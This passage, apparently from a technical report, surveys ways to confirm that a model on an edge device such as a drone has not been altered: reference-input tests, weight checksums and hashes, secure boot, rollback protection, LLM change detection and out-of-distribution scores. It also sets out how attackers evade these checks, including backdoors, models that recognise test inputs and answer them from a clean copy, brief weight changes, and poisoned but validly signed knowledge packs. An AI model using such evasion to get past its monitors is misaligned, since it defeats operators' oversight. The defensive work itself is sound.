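A test needs 59 inputs to have a 95% chance of detecting a change that affects one input in twenty (p = 0.05), and 2,995 if the change affects one in a thousand (p = 0.001). On the small board that Kiri and colleagues used, where an inference took about 1.16 seconds, the first test would take a little over a minute and the second nearly an hour. If the inputs were uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, at about 150 kilobytes each, storing them would take about 9 megabytes for the first test and about 450 megabytes for the second.

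The formula holds only if the inputs are drawn independently from the population in which p was measured. Consecutive video frames are not independent, because a change that does not affect the output for one frame will probably not affect it for the next. If the 59 images come from ten short clips, each made up of nearly identical frames, they may be equivalent to only ten independent inputs, which would lower the chance of detection from 95% to 40%. Running the same 59 images again later will not reveal a change that the first run did not detect.

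Detection also depends on which inputs the operators test. A change may affect 5% of the frames the drone captures in flight but none of the tidy photographs the operators chose. If a backdoor changes the model's output only when a trigger is present, p is zero for inputs without the trigger, and no value of k is large enough to detect it.

### Inputs that react to small changes

If random inputs are inefficient, the operators can look for ones whose answers change more easily. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, developed an early method for customers who wanted to check a model on somebody else's cloud servers. They started from an ordinary image and adjusted its pixels slightly to find an input v for which the outputs depend as strongly as possible on the weights:

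v = argmax_x ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

Here f(W, x) is the model's output for input x with weights W. The derivative measures how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly, and the formula selects the image with the largest total. Limits on the adjustment keep the image looking natural.

One such image can still miss a change, because many networks contain units that output zero for a given image, and a small change to the weights leading out of those units does not affect the result. The researchers therefore generated many candidate images and selected them one at a time, each time choosing the one that activated the most units not activated by the images already selected.

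They reported detecting more than 99% of modifications with fewer than ten inputs when they could see only the top label, and with fewer than three when they could see more of the output. The tests included a face recogniser with a hidden trigger and a traffic-sign classifier altered to misread stop signs. They optimised the images only for the last layer's weights, reasoning that all attacks known at the time changed that layer. This assumption does not cover attacks that leave the last layer unchanged.

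Later methods search for sensitive inputs in other ways, often by looking near a decision boundary, where a model is almost undecided between labels. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five of these methods on nine combinations of image model and dataset. It tested them on 30 modified versions of each model, made by retraining, planting backdoors, flipping bits, quantizing and pruning, among other means. The table gives the average share of labels that changed and the number of inputs needed, by the formula above, for a 95% chance of at least one change. The last column is explained later.

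| Method | How it picks inputs | Labels that changed | Inputs for 95% | Test inputs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF (2025) | Near steep decision boundaries | 49.4% | 5 | 100% |
| IBSF | Where several labels are almost tied | 45.8% | 5 | 99.9% |
| PublicCheck | Generated images close to where the label changes | 29.4% | 9 | 98.1% |
| MiSentry (2024) | Where the original disagrees most with modified copies | 20.8% | 13 | 96.1% |
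| SSF (2019) | A later version of the method of He and colleagues | 13.0% | 22 | 99.8% |
| Ordinary images | No special selection | 7.1% | 41 | 1.2%, by mistake |

The best methods need about an eighth as many inputs as testing with ordinary images does. SSF does worse here than the early results suggested. Each input has a 13% chance of detecting a modification, so ten inputs have only a 75% chance. The two studies used different models and modifications, so both figures could be right, but the newer one is a reason not to rely on ten inputs.

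These figures are all averages over many modifications, so the input counts are optimistic. If half the modifications changed 14% of labels and the other half changed none, the average would still be 7%, but no number of inputs would reveal the second half. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will choose modifications of that second kind.

### How much difference to tolerate

Numerical noise sets the lower limit on the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large language model, with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. Much of that variation came from the server, which processes several customers' requests together and adds numbers in an order that depends on the load.

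A drone that processes one frame at a time on its own chip can give identical results on repeated runs, provided the model, software and device are fixed and its routines always add numbers in the same order. The watchdog can then check for an exact match with the recorded outputs. This is an advantage over remote testing, but the operators have to confirm that results repeat on the actual device, because some libraries divide work between processor cores in an order that varies.

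Where results do vary, the operators should measure the variation and use it to set the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues ran the approved model on trusted hardware, calculated a score for how far each result differed from the reference, and set the alarm threshold from the spread of those scores. The operators can do the same with the repeated runs from the recording procedure, setting a separate tolerance for each input because results vary more for some inputs than for others.

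A longer test has more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose noise pushes each reference input past its tolerance once in a thousand runs, and a single mismatch sets off the alarm. By the same formula as before, a test with 59 inputs raises a false alarm 5.7% of the time, and one with 2,995 inputs does so 95% of the time, which makes the longer test useless under that rule.

One remedy is to require several mismatches. Hoque and colleagues use the binomial distribution, which again assumes independence, to calculate how many inputs it takes to see at least m changed labels. For ordinary images with a 7% chance of a changed label, it takes 42 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, and 221 to have the same chance of seeing at least ten. Protection from noise therefore requires roughly five times as many inputs here. Exact repeatability is worth some engineering effort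 because it removes the need for these extra inputs.

Noise is a bigger problem with sensitive inputs. An image close to a decision boundary changes label after a tiny change to the weights, but a tiny rounding difference can also change it. This does no harm on a device whose outputs repeat exactly. If the device is noisy, the operators should discard any image whose label changes during recording, or ignore the label and compare the image's scores within a tolerance.

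### Why the inputs should be secret and varied

An attacker who knows the reference images can retrain the altered model to give the stored answer to each one. This makes p zero for the stored set, however many other inputs the change affects. The images therefore need protected storage, and each drone should carry a different set so that capturing one drone does not reveal the images used by the others.

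Keeping the individual images secret may not be enough. Hoque and colleagues considered a dishonest service that keeps a copy of the original model, uses it to answer any test it recognises, and answers everyone else from the altered model. They trained a classifier to recognise test inputs from the model's internal values and outputs and, for one method, from image statistics. If the service knew which method had produced the tests, the classifier recognised between 96% and 100% of them without having seen those particular images (last column of the earlier table). It mistook about 1% of ordinary images for tests.

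This made sensitive inputs less efficient than ordinary images. To see ten changed labels with 95% probability, a tester now needed 2,589 inputs from MiSentry or 4,082 from PublicCheck, compared with 221 ordinary images. The filter also removed the most sensitive tests more often, so the remaining ones were weaker than if it had removed tests regardless of sensitivity.

Part of the problem is unavoidable. If modifying the model changes the labels of test inputs more often than those of ordinary ones, by a margin Δ, somebody can run a modified copy, see which labels change, and tell the two kinds of input apart with an expected accuracy of at least (1 + Δ)/2, counting both kinds equally. For SDBF, Δ was 0.42, which gives 71%. The trained classifiers did much better because the methods also leave other traces in the images they produce. When Hoque and colleagues designed inputs that were harder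 to recognise, the share of changed labels fell to 7.2%, barely above that of ordinary images.

The advantage survived in some cases where the service had prepared for the wrong method. In the most favourable case, the tester needed 66 inputs from PublicCheck, less than a third of the number of ordinary images required. So it helps if the attacker does not know how the operators chose their inputs, but the operators should not depend on this.

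To carry out this attack on the drone, the attacker has to store a second model alongside the edited one and run code that inspects every frame and switches between them. The extra model and code may not fit on a board with 256 kilobytes of working memory. Sensitive inputs are still useful for detecting changes made without such code, including memory faults, faulty updates and crude replacement of the model. Ordinary images are safer against an attacker who controls the main computer, although the attacker could still recognise them as tests if, for example, a sunlit road appeared in the middle of a night flight.

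A mixture of ordinary and sensitive images covers both possibilities. The operators could store 3,000 images, mostly ordinary frames from past flights, and have the watchdog draw 60 at random for each check. If it uses every image once before repeating any, it will get through the set in 50 checks, each taking about 70 seconds on the slow board described earlier. This splits the hour-long test into short pieces, and the attacker cannot predict the next selection, but a rare change may go unnoticed for many hours.

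### Fixed prompts for local language models

Some edge devices run a language model, for example to answer a mechanic's questions where there is no network. The model's wording may vary from one run to the next even if nothing has changed, which makes whole answers awkward to compare. It is more useful to compare the probabilities the model assigns, at each step, to every token that could come next. A baseline can store the logarithms of these probabilities for a few fixed prompts.

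Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, showed how little text this takes. Their prompt was the single letter "x", and they asked for one token in return. They repeated the request, averaged the log probability of each token, and calculated the distance between the old averages a and the new ones b over n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|

To judge whether S was larger than noise would produce, they pooled the old and new measurements, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and counted how often the distance between the groups was at least S. If this happened rarely, they concluded that the model had changed.

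On 290 modified versions of five small language models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915 and could detect a single step of retraining. Longer prompts improved the AUC by only about 0.01. The method was weakest at detecting LoRA, a common form of retraining that takes little computing power and learns a small addition to the weights. One LoRA step moved the weights of one model several thousand times less than one ordinary step did, and every method in the comparison had difficulty detecting LoRA retraining. This is an important gap because an attacker with little computing power might well choose LoRA.

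Many remote services return only text, without probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes from text alone by using border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to its minimum. The model then alternates between the two tokens when given a border input, and even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. Such a small change would not show up with a prompt that has one clear favourite, because the model would keep producing that token.

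B3IT finds such prompts by sending many short candidates three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. In tests on nine models, with five prompts and three samples per prompt, it reached an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of retraining. The next-best method that used only text reached 0.61 at a similar cost. Five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled fifty times, which supports using varied inputs. Using several prompts also reduces the effect of chance, because a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time.

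Both methods have also run against commercial services:

| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| Services monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Duration | More than four months, hourly | 23 days, daily |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Confirmation | None from the providers that the researchers contacted | A provider's public change log matches one |

The field results show that such monitoring is affordable and that remote services do change. They are poor evidence of its accuracy, because nobody outside the providers knows how many changes actually occurred. The researchers also say that log-probability tracking cannot distinguish an altered model from altered servers or software.

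A local check can also use short prompts, and several different prompts rather than one repeated. It has better information than a remote test, because a watchdog on the device can read the whole list of probabilities for each token, while a remote service that returns probabilities typically gives only 5 to 20. If the device's results repeat exactly, the watchdog can compare stored and current values directly, without border inputs or random splits. Border inputs are still an option for a sealed product that shows only text, if its answers vary enough for ties to appear. A record of software versions helps show whether the model or its surroundings changed, which remote testers cannot determine.

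The alarm rules for remote services do not suit disconnected devices. B3IT counted a change only after its measurements had stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four more. A six-hour drone flight is too short for that rule, so the operators need to set the drone's thresholds in advance.

A one-token test also covers only part of what a language model does. Chauvin and colleagues note that a change to when the model stops generating text may leave the first token unchanged. Prompting with the letter "x" is also unlikely to reveal false passages in a document store, like those Feretzakis and Papaspyridis planted. To detect these, the baseline needs full questions that go through the document search, with answers the operators have checked.

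### A baseline made only in summer

Suppose the operators record the drone's whole baseline in July and fly the drone in January. The stored reference images still pass because they are the same images as in July, but the live figures can change with the weather. Say that 2% of live frames scored below 0.5 in July, and the watchdog raises an alarm above 5%. If snow pushes the share to 20%, the alarm will sound throughout the flight although nobody has touched the model.

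The operators might respond by raising the limit to 25% so that one baseline covers both seasons. This would stop the false alarms in January, but the following July an attacker could lower the scores on a fifth of all frames without exceeding the limit.

The reference inputs can also miss a change that only affects conditions they don't include. Suppose a change alters the label on 5% of snowy frames and on no summer ones. The 59 images that previously gave a 95% chance of detection would have no chance of detecting this change, because they all show summer. If half the images showed snow, p for the mixed set would be 0.025, and 59 images would detect the change 78% of the time. Reaching 95% again would take 119 images.

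Temperature can also affect the physical measurements. A power template recorded in a warm workshop may not match the same chip's power use at −15 °C, and if a processor slows down when hot, its latency will vary with the season.

Separate baselines for summer and winter avoid the need for a single wide limit. To choose between them, the watchdog can rely more safely on the date and outside temperature than on the camera, since an attacker may control what the camera sees. When no baseline fits, "not covered" is a more accurate result than a pass or an alarm. A team that starts in May will have trouble collecting winter data, but it can use snowy images from another source as reference inputs, because the test requires only the approved model's answers to them. Normal ranges for live confidence depend on the drone's own camera and surroundings, so the team may have to wait for snow to record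 them.

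## Checking that files and memory are unchanged

Snow can change the output of the drone's model, but it does not alter the model's weights. The drone can therefore compare the weights with the approved version in any season and require every bit to match. This comparison is only useful if the drone checks the right copy of the weights, at the right time, with software that nobody has altered.

### From power-on to a loaded model

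Secure boot makes it harder to tamper with the checking software by starting from code that an attacker cannot rewrite. When the drone powers up, it runs a program from the chip's permanent memory. That program checks the signature on the bootloader, the software that starts the operating system, and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. The bootloader then checks the operating system in the same way. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain of checks for an Arm device, which also covers the file that tells the operating system what hardware is present.

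The chain of checks ends with the operating system, so the drone must check the model separately when loading it. Before the flight, the operators can list the hash of every file that matters, including the model, its settings and the watchdog's baseline. They sign the list with a private key that stays at the base, and the drone carries only the matching public key. The drone verifies the list's signature, hashes each file, and loads the model only if every hash matches the list. An enemy who captures the drone can read the public key but cannot use it to sign a new list.

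Dhekne's tool needed only a few seconds per gibibyte, which is a small cost for something that happens once per flight.

### The gap between checking and using

If the drone hashes the model file, finds a match, and reopens the file two seconds later to load it, an attacker can swap the file in between and get an altered model past the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The drone can avoid it by reading the file into memory once, then hashing and running that same copy.

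*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a wider gap on computers with a separate graphics processor. The main processor usually hashes the weights to check them, then sends them to the graphics processor, which runs the model. Someone with access to the connection or the graphics memory can change the weights after this check. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor instead.

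SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes data in order, so thousands of small processor cores do little to speed up hashing one long file. The proposal therefore splits the model into chunks, hashes many of them at once, and combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets a device recheck a single chunk later. With 32 chunks, the device needs only five other stored hashes to check one chunk against the signed hash at the top of the tree.

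Spoczynski and Melara claim that their method cuts the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they publish no timings and leave small edge devices to future work. Their sample code also contains the gap they want to remove, because it reads the model file once to hash it and then opens it again to load the model. The listing shows only the key methods, so the full software may avoid the problem, but anyone who copied the published code would have the same gap.

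Even a perfect check at loading cannot detect later changes. *FATCAT* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that alters a model in memory while leaving its stored file intact, on a device assumed to have authenticated boot and protected files. To catch such a change, the watchdog has to keep checking while the model runs.

### Checksums and hashes during inference

Two methods from 2021 check that image classifiers are unchanged. They respond to research showing that changing a few bits can ruin a model. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports tests in which changing ten well-chosen bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common classifier, from about 70% to 0.18%.

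A cryptographic hash would detect this, but computing one over all the weights for every frame takes too long. Li and colleagues use a much cheaper sum. They divide the weights, which are 8-bit whole numbers, into groups of up to several hundred. A secret key determines which weights have their sign reversed, and the method adds up the group to get a total M. It then stores two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

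S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The most damaging change to an 8-bit weight flips its highest bit, which moves the weight by 128. If M was 300, S_B was 0, because 300/128 rounds down to 2, which is even. After the change, M is either 172 or 428. Dividing by 128 and rounding down gives 1 or 3, both odd, so S_B becomes 1 and the group fails the check.

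Two such changes in the same direction leave S_B unchanged, but they move M by 256, which alters S_A. The method misses two changes in opposite directions because they leave M unchanged. The secret key makes this hard for an attacker to arrange, as does a secret rule that builds each group from weights scattered across the layer.

On average, the method detected 9.6 of the ten changed bits in ResNet-18, and a watchdog needs to detect only one to raise an alarm. The method checks each group of weights as the processor fetches it from main memory, so very little time passes between check and use. The stored bits take up 5.6 kilobytes. The advertised overhead of less than 1% of inference time excludes the scattering. With scattering included, the overhead was 1.8%, about a fifth of what a conventional error-detecting code added in the same simulation.

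The method can also repair some of the damage by setting every weight in a failed group to zero. This raised accuracy from 0.18% to about 61% with groups of 512 weights, and to 66% with groups of 128. The repair makes sense after a hardware fault, but it is less reassuring if an attacker can keep changing weights.

Two bits per group work well because Li and colleagues designed them to catch attacks that change a weight's highest bit. Changes to lower bits can leave both stored bits unchanged. The researchers estimate that an attacker who avoids the highest bit needs about three times as many changes to do similar damage, and they suggest storing a third bit to cover the next-highest one. Replacing the whole model would be far easier to detect. Even if each group had a one-in-four chance of matching by luck, all of ResNet-18's more than 22,000 groups would have to match for the replacement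 to go unnoticed.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, check whole layers, but only a few of them. Each chosen layer gets one 8-bit hash, which the method builds up one weight at a time:

h_n = T[h_(n−1) ⊕ x_n]

Here x_n is the next weight, h_(n−1) is the hash so far, and ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. T is a shuffled list of the numbers from 0 to 255. Because every number appears in T exactly once, a change to a single weight always changes the final hash. If several weights change, the hash has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same. The operators keep the order of the weights secret, so an attacker cannot work out which changes would cancel out.

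To choose which layers to hash, the researchers estimate how much the model's error would grow if each weight changed sign, then rank the layers by their five most sensitive weights. In 50 attacks on each of six classifiers, hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack. MobileNetV2, which has 53 layers, needed five, and hashing only three detected 96.2% of attacks. There were no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash.

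The perfect score depends on how the attacker behaves. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows which layers have a hash, but the attack in their tests did not use that knowledge and kept choosing the most damaging bits, which tend to lie in the layers the method protects. Someone who wants the drone to misread one type of lorry and otherwise work normally could leave those layers alone. Hashing all 53 layers of MobileNetV2 would close this gap and need under 14 kilobytes of storage, but the researchers do not report how long the hashing would take.

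They also report that their check is more than 170 times faster than that of Li and colleagues, relative to inference time. The comparison is skewed in favour of the newer method, which hashed only seven or eight layers, while the older one covered the whole model. ResNet-18 inference also took nearly 21 seconds on the main processor of their board, compared with about 3.3 seconds in the earlier simulation, so the same overhead would be a smaller share of inference time.

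### Random checks of a few layers

Language models that run on small devices now have billions of weights, many times more than these classifiers. Zhang and colleagues therefore check only a random sample of layers. They designed the procedure for a manufacturer that wants to stop resellers from loading unauthorised models onto its hardware, but a watchdog can use it too.

Before deployment, engineers very slightly adjust the weights of each layer to embed a watermark, a secret pattern of about 20 bits. A trusted execution environment on the device stores encrypted inputs for every layer. For each check, it copies randomly chosen layers into its own memory, runs the stored inputs through them, and decodes the pattern from the results. If even one bit is wrong, the model is stopped. The adjustment changed accuracy on standard language tests by an average of 0.15 percentage points or less.

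On an eight-core Arm board, a check every 100 tokens added 8–9% to the time per token. Running the whole model inside the trusted area made each token take roughly six or seven times as long, so periodic checking is more practical on this hardware.

The detection tests were less demanding. Zhang and colleagues retrained four layers of a 32-layer model, then all 32, and every retrained layer failed its check. They did not test changing only a few bits, which might leave a layer's whole watermark readable. A plain hash of the sampled layers would detect any change to them, so it seems better for a watchdog that already knows the approved weights, but they do not compare hashing with their watermark.

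They also assume that the operating system is trustworthy. Without further protection, an attacker could keep an intact copy of the model for the checks and run a different one. The design relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, to confirm that the sampled model is the one in use. The researchers explain why this should work but did not test it with an attack.

The formula for reference inputs also describes how well this sampling works. In the 32-layer model, each round checks four layers. If an attacker has altered one layer, a round finds it with probability 4/32, or 12.5%. After r independent rounds, the probability of having found it is:

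1 − (1 − 4/32)^r

This gives 74% after ten rounds and 93% after 20. If the attacker has altered t layers, the formula becomes:

1 − [C(32 − t, 4) / C(32, 4)]^r

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. The table assumes that any altered layer fails when the watchdog checks it.

| Altered layers | Found in one round | Found within 20 rounds | Rounds for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 93% | 23 |
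| 2 | 23.8% | 99.6% | 12 |
| 4 | 43.1% | More than 99.9% | 6 |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The first row matters most because an attacker may need to alter only one layer. In one set of attacks that Paul and Zuzak tested, all the changes were in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a 36-layer model with four altered layers, and calculate that the attacker has a 0.7% chance of escaping detection for ten rounds. With one altered layer, that chance would be 31%.

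### How long a change goes unnoticed

The interval between checks limits how quickly the watchdog can react. If it hashes the whole model every eight minutes, a lasting change goes unnoticed for four minutes on average and eight at most, ignoring hashing time. Checking four random layers every minute reads the same amount of data, but the average delay in detecting a single altered layer rises to seven and a half minutes, and in about one case in twenty the delay exceeds 22 minutes.

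Random sampling is therefore slower for the same work, because it keeps rechecking some layers while others go unchecked. However, each interruption is short, and an attacker cannot predict which layers will be checked next. A compromise is to shuffle the 32 layers, check four a minute until none remain, and shuffle again. This finds a lasting change in under five minutes on average and within fifteen at worst. But an attacker who can see which layers the watchdog has read knows that it will not read them again until the next shuffle.

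Brief changes are much harder to catch. If an attacker alters the weights for two seconds and then restores them, an instantaneous check of the whole model once a minute has a 1 in 30 chance of falling within those two seconds. If the check covers only four random layers, its chance of finding one altered layer is 1 in 240. At ten frames a second, the drone could mislabel 20 frames in those two seconds, which may be enough to send it down the wrong road. A checksum that runs with every inference is better suited to this case, but it covers only the weights, so it would miss a fault in the calculation itself.

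Checking more often takes processor time away from the model. The 1-gigahertz board that Carpent and colleagues tested would need about a minute to hash a 2-gigabyte model, so one pass every ten minutes would use about a tenth of the processor's time. During that minute, an attacker can change a part that the watchdog has already read, and the watchdog won't detect the change until the next pass.

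### Checking through the power supply

Paul and Zuzak measure power instead of reading the weights. They record 500 runs of the same input and keep only a narrow band around 225 kilohertz, where the model's activity showed up on their microcontroller. One run becomes the power template, and they compare the other 499 with it to see how much approved runs vary.

At each later check, the watchdog uses the Mann-Whitney U test to estimate how likely the difference between the new runs and the approved ones would be if nothing had changed. It raises an alarm if that probability is below a threshold, which Paul and Zuzak set at 0.00001. Measuring only the last layer was enough, because a change in an earlier layer affects everything computed after it. In a separate test on a small digit-recognition model, the method detected all 100 cases in which the researchers had changed a single bit.

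The method's perfect results depend on using five runs per check. With three, it detected 9% to 84% of altered models, depending on the model and the attack, and raised false alarms on 26% to 77% of unaltered ones. That is an abrupt improvement for two extra runs, so another laboratory should reproduce the result before anyone relies on it.

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the model's software. Malware that can falsify a hash would also have to imitate the chip's electrical activity. However, every device needs its own template, and the operators must record a new one after each model update. An alarm is also less specific than a failed layer hash, because a failing component can trigger it too, whereas the hash shows that the weights differ and in which layer.

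The table compares the methods by the smallest change each one detected. The research on watermarks and graphics processors provides the least evidence of how small a change its methods can detect.

| Method | When it checks | Smallest change detected in tests | Added time | Test hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed checksums, Li and colleagues | As the processor fetches weights | Most single changes to a weight's highest bit | 1.8% to 5.3% of inference time | Simulated Arm processor |
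| Layer hashes, Javaheripi and Koushanfar | During inference, on chosen layers | Attacks averaging three changed bits | 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds | Jetson TX2 board |
| Random layers, Zhang and colleagues | Every 100 tokens | Four retrained layers | 8.3% to 9.3% per token | Eight-core Arm board |
| Hashing on the graphics processor, Spoczynski and Melara | At loading or at set intervals | None reported | None reported | Intel graphics processors |
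| Power traces, Paul and Zuzak | When the watchdog runs the fixed input | One changed bit | Five inferences per check | Cortex-M4 microcontroller |

For a drone with an ordinary image classifier, the evidence best supports a full hash when the model loads and keyed checksums in flight. Sampling is more useful for a local language model that is too large to hash often. The power method is an option for a ground sensor. Nobody has tested any of these methods on a drone in flight.

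### Signed packages and old versions

A signature stays valid after the file it covers has become unsafe. Suppose the operators replaced last year's model because a painted pattern could fool it. The old model still has a genuine signature, so an attacker who reinstalls it gives the drone a known weakness without forging anything. Preventing such a rollback takes more information in the signed list:

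- A sequence number that rises with each release. The drone remembers the highest number it has installed and refuses anything that is not higher.
- An expiry date, after which the drone no longer accepts the package.
- The identity of the signing key, which the drone compares with a list of revoked keys.
- The hardware and software that the package needs, so that the drone does not install a genuine file meant for another system.

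The model and its baseline should share one list and one sequence number. If the operators sign them separately, an attacker might install last year's model together with last year's baseline, and the two would match. Pairing an old baseline with the current model would instead cause constant false alarms.

Disconnection weakens two of these protections. A drone without a link cannot receive notice that its operators have revoked a key, so it will keep accepting that key until notice arrives. An expiry date limits the damage, but a sensor on a thirty-day mission needs packages that stay valid for at least thirty days. Expiry also depends on the device's clock, and someone who can turn the clock back can make the device accept an expired package. The stored sequence number also needs protection from tampering, because resetting it would allow a rollback.

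In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis published tests of these measures on the Raspberry Pi 5. Verifying the signature and SHA-256 hashes of their knowledge pack took about 4.5 milliseconds. The Pi would have taken about 29 minutes to prepare the passages for searching, so it makes sense to build the pack elsewhere and only verify it on the device. The pack was small, however, and a model of several gigabytes would take seconds to hash.

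The researchers then tried nine attacks on the update process. A check of the signature and hashes alone accepted six of them. A fuller check, which also looked at the version, expiry date, revoked keys and compatibility, rejected all nine. These results show that attacks can pass a signature and hash check, but the researchers designed this small set themselves, so it can't be used to estimate how often real attacks succeed.

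Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found a mistake in their first version of the fuller check during a review. The software accepted a signature from any key it knew, then looked up whether the key named in the list was revoked. An attacker with a revoked key could sign a package, name the current key in the list, and pass both steps. They made the software verify the signature with the named key only, and repeated all the tests. Operators who write their own update software should test this case, since each step of the faulty check looks correct by itself.

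### What an intact hash proves

A matching cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, is extremely strong evidence that the watchdog read the same bytes the operators approved, because there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Behavioural tests provide far weaker evidence. A hash also detects changes that would not affect the model's output on any reference input. The short checksums used during inference are weaker than a cryptographic hash because they depend on the attacker not knowing their secrets.

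A mismatch is almost as informative, although it does not prove an attack, because memory can fail without anyone's help.

A match does not show whether files that the operators left off the list have changed, such as a separate settings file containing an alarm threshold. It also does not show that the approved content was good. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's poisoned pack had a valid signature and passed every check in the fuller set, but it reduced correct answers to the 30 targeted questions to zero.

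Three further checks on the answers did little better. They tested whether the retrieved passages resembled the question, whether the answer appeared in a passage, and whether a passage supported it. Of the 14 planted answers the model gave, 13 passed all three checks, because the false passages closely matched the questions and supported the false answers.

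## Monitoring live inputs and outputs

A check of files and memory can't detect false passages that carry a valid signature, or a pattern painted on a lorry to fool the model. To catch either, the watchdog has to examine the model's inputs and outputs. It has no correct answers to compare them with in flight, so it can only measure how far each frame or output departs from the baseline the operators recorded before deployment. This is indirect evidence of error, because the model may label a strange frame correctly or an ordinary one wrongly.

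Some drift tests avoid the problem by comparing the model's answers with a person's. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) describes a car in which the driver and the model both respond to the same road. A test called ECDD records 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. It signals drift when an average weighted towards recent values rises well above the long-run average. This takes almost no computation beyond the inference itself, but it requires a driver, which a drone doesn't have.

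### Scoring a single frame

The cheapest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier produces a raw number f_i(x) for each label i, then converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

With T = 1, the largest share is the confidence score that the drone already reports. The watchdog flags frames that score below a threshold. But a network can give a very high score to an input unlike any in its training data, and a good adversarial pattern produces a high score for the wrong label, so this check can miss both.

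ODIN, the label-free method in the same study, tries to sharpen this score. It sets T above 1, which evens out the shares, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top share:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_i S_i(x; T))

Familiar images tend to gain more from this nudge than unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between the two groups. The method requires a second inference and a backward calculation through the network to find the direction of the nudge. Davalas and colleagues consider this extra computation manageable for small models, but much of the software for small devices can only run a model forwards.

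A different approach measures how far the frame's activations lie from those in the baseline. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x)² = min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c)

Here z(x) is the list of activations just before the output, μ_c is the average list for label c in the baseline, and Σ measures how much the activations vary and which ones vary together. Unusual combinations of activations increase the distance much more than differences that are common among normal frames.

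For a classifier with 512 activations at that point, such as ResNet-18, Σ⁻¹ takes up about one megabyte. The calculation takes under 300,000 multiplications for ten labels, compared with nearly two billion for the inference. However, the matrix would not fit on a board with 256 kilobytes of working memory. Storing only each activation's variance reduces the storage to two kilobytes, but the score then does not reflect unusual combinations of activations.

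### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

Benchmarks usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. This share is called FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%), which is confusing here because it measures the detector's misses. The threshold fixes the false alarm rate at 5%.

OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, adds detectors to classifiers that are already trained. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark separates near cases, which resemble the training images, from far ones. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the near cases include photographs from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the far ones include handwritten digits and house numbers.

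The table shows results for plain confidence from *AOE* (2026), for a method based on a vision-language model from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), for a combination of Mahalanobis distances from *BootOOD* (2025), and for the best of 21 detectors from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026).

| Score | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% |
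| Plain confidence | CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% |
| Plain confidence | CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% |
| Plain confidence | CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% |
| Vision-language method | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near (the NINCO set) | 60.9% |
| Vision-language method | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far (textures) | 18.2% |
| Combined Mahalanobis distances | CIFAR-100 | Near | 95.8% |
| Best of 21 detectors | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | From ImageNet's own validation set | 64.4% |

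Campbell's targets are at least 90% detection (a miss rate of at most 10%) and at most 5% false positives. None of these results comes close. The vision-language method did much better on an easier case, missing about 0.01% of handwritten digits when the familiar images were CIFAR-100 photographs, but a drone classifier is much more likely to encounter an unfamiliar lorry than a handwritten digit.

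A score can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, as results for the Mahalanobis distance show. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a score from this family was the best or within 2.3 percentage points of the best for each of eight classifiers. In *BootOOD*, the combined version had an AUC of 0.467 on the near cases, slightly worse than guessing. Operators therefore have to test the candidate scores on their own model and images.

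Some of the published misses are due to errors in the tests. When *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cleaned 11 popular sets of unfamiliar images, the average miss rate fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The 64.4% miss rate comes from the benchmark's own, harder set, so correcting labels in other sets does not lower it.

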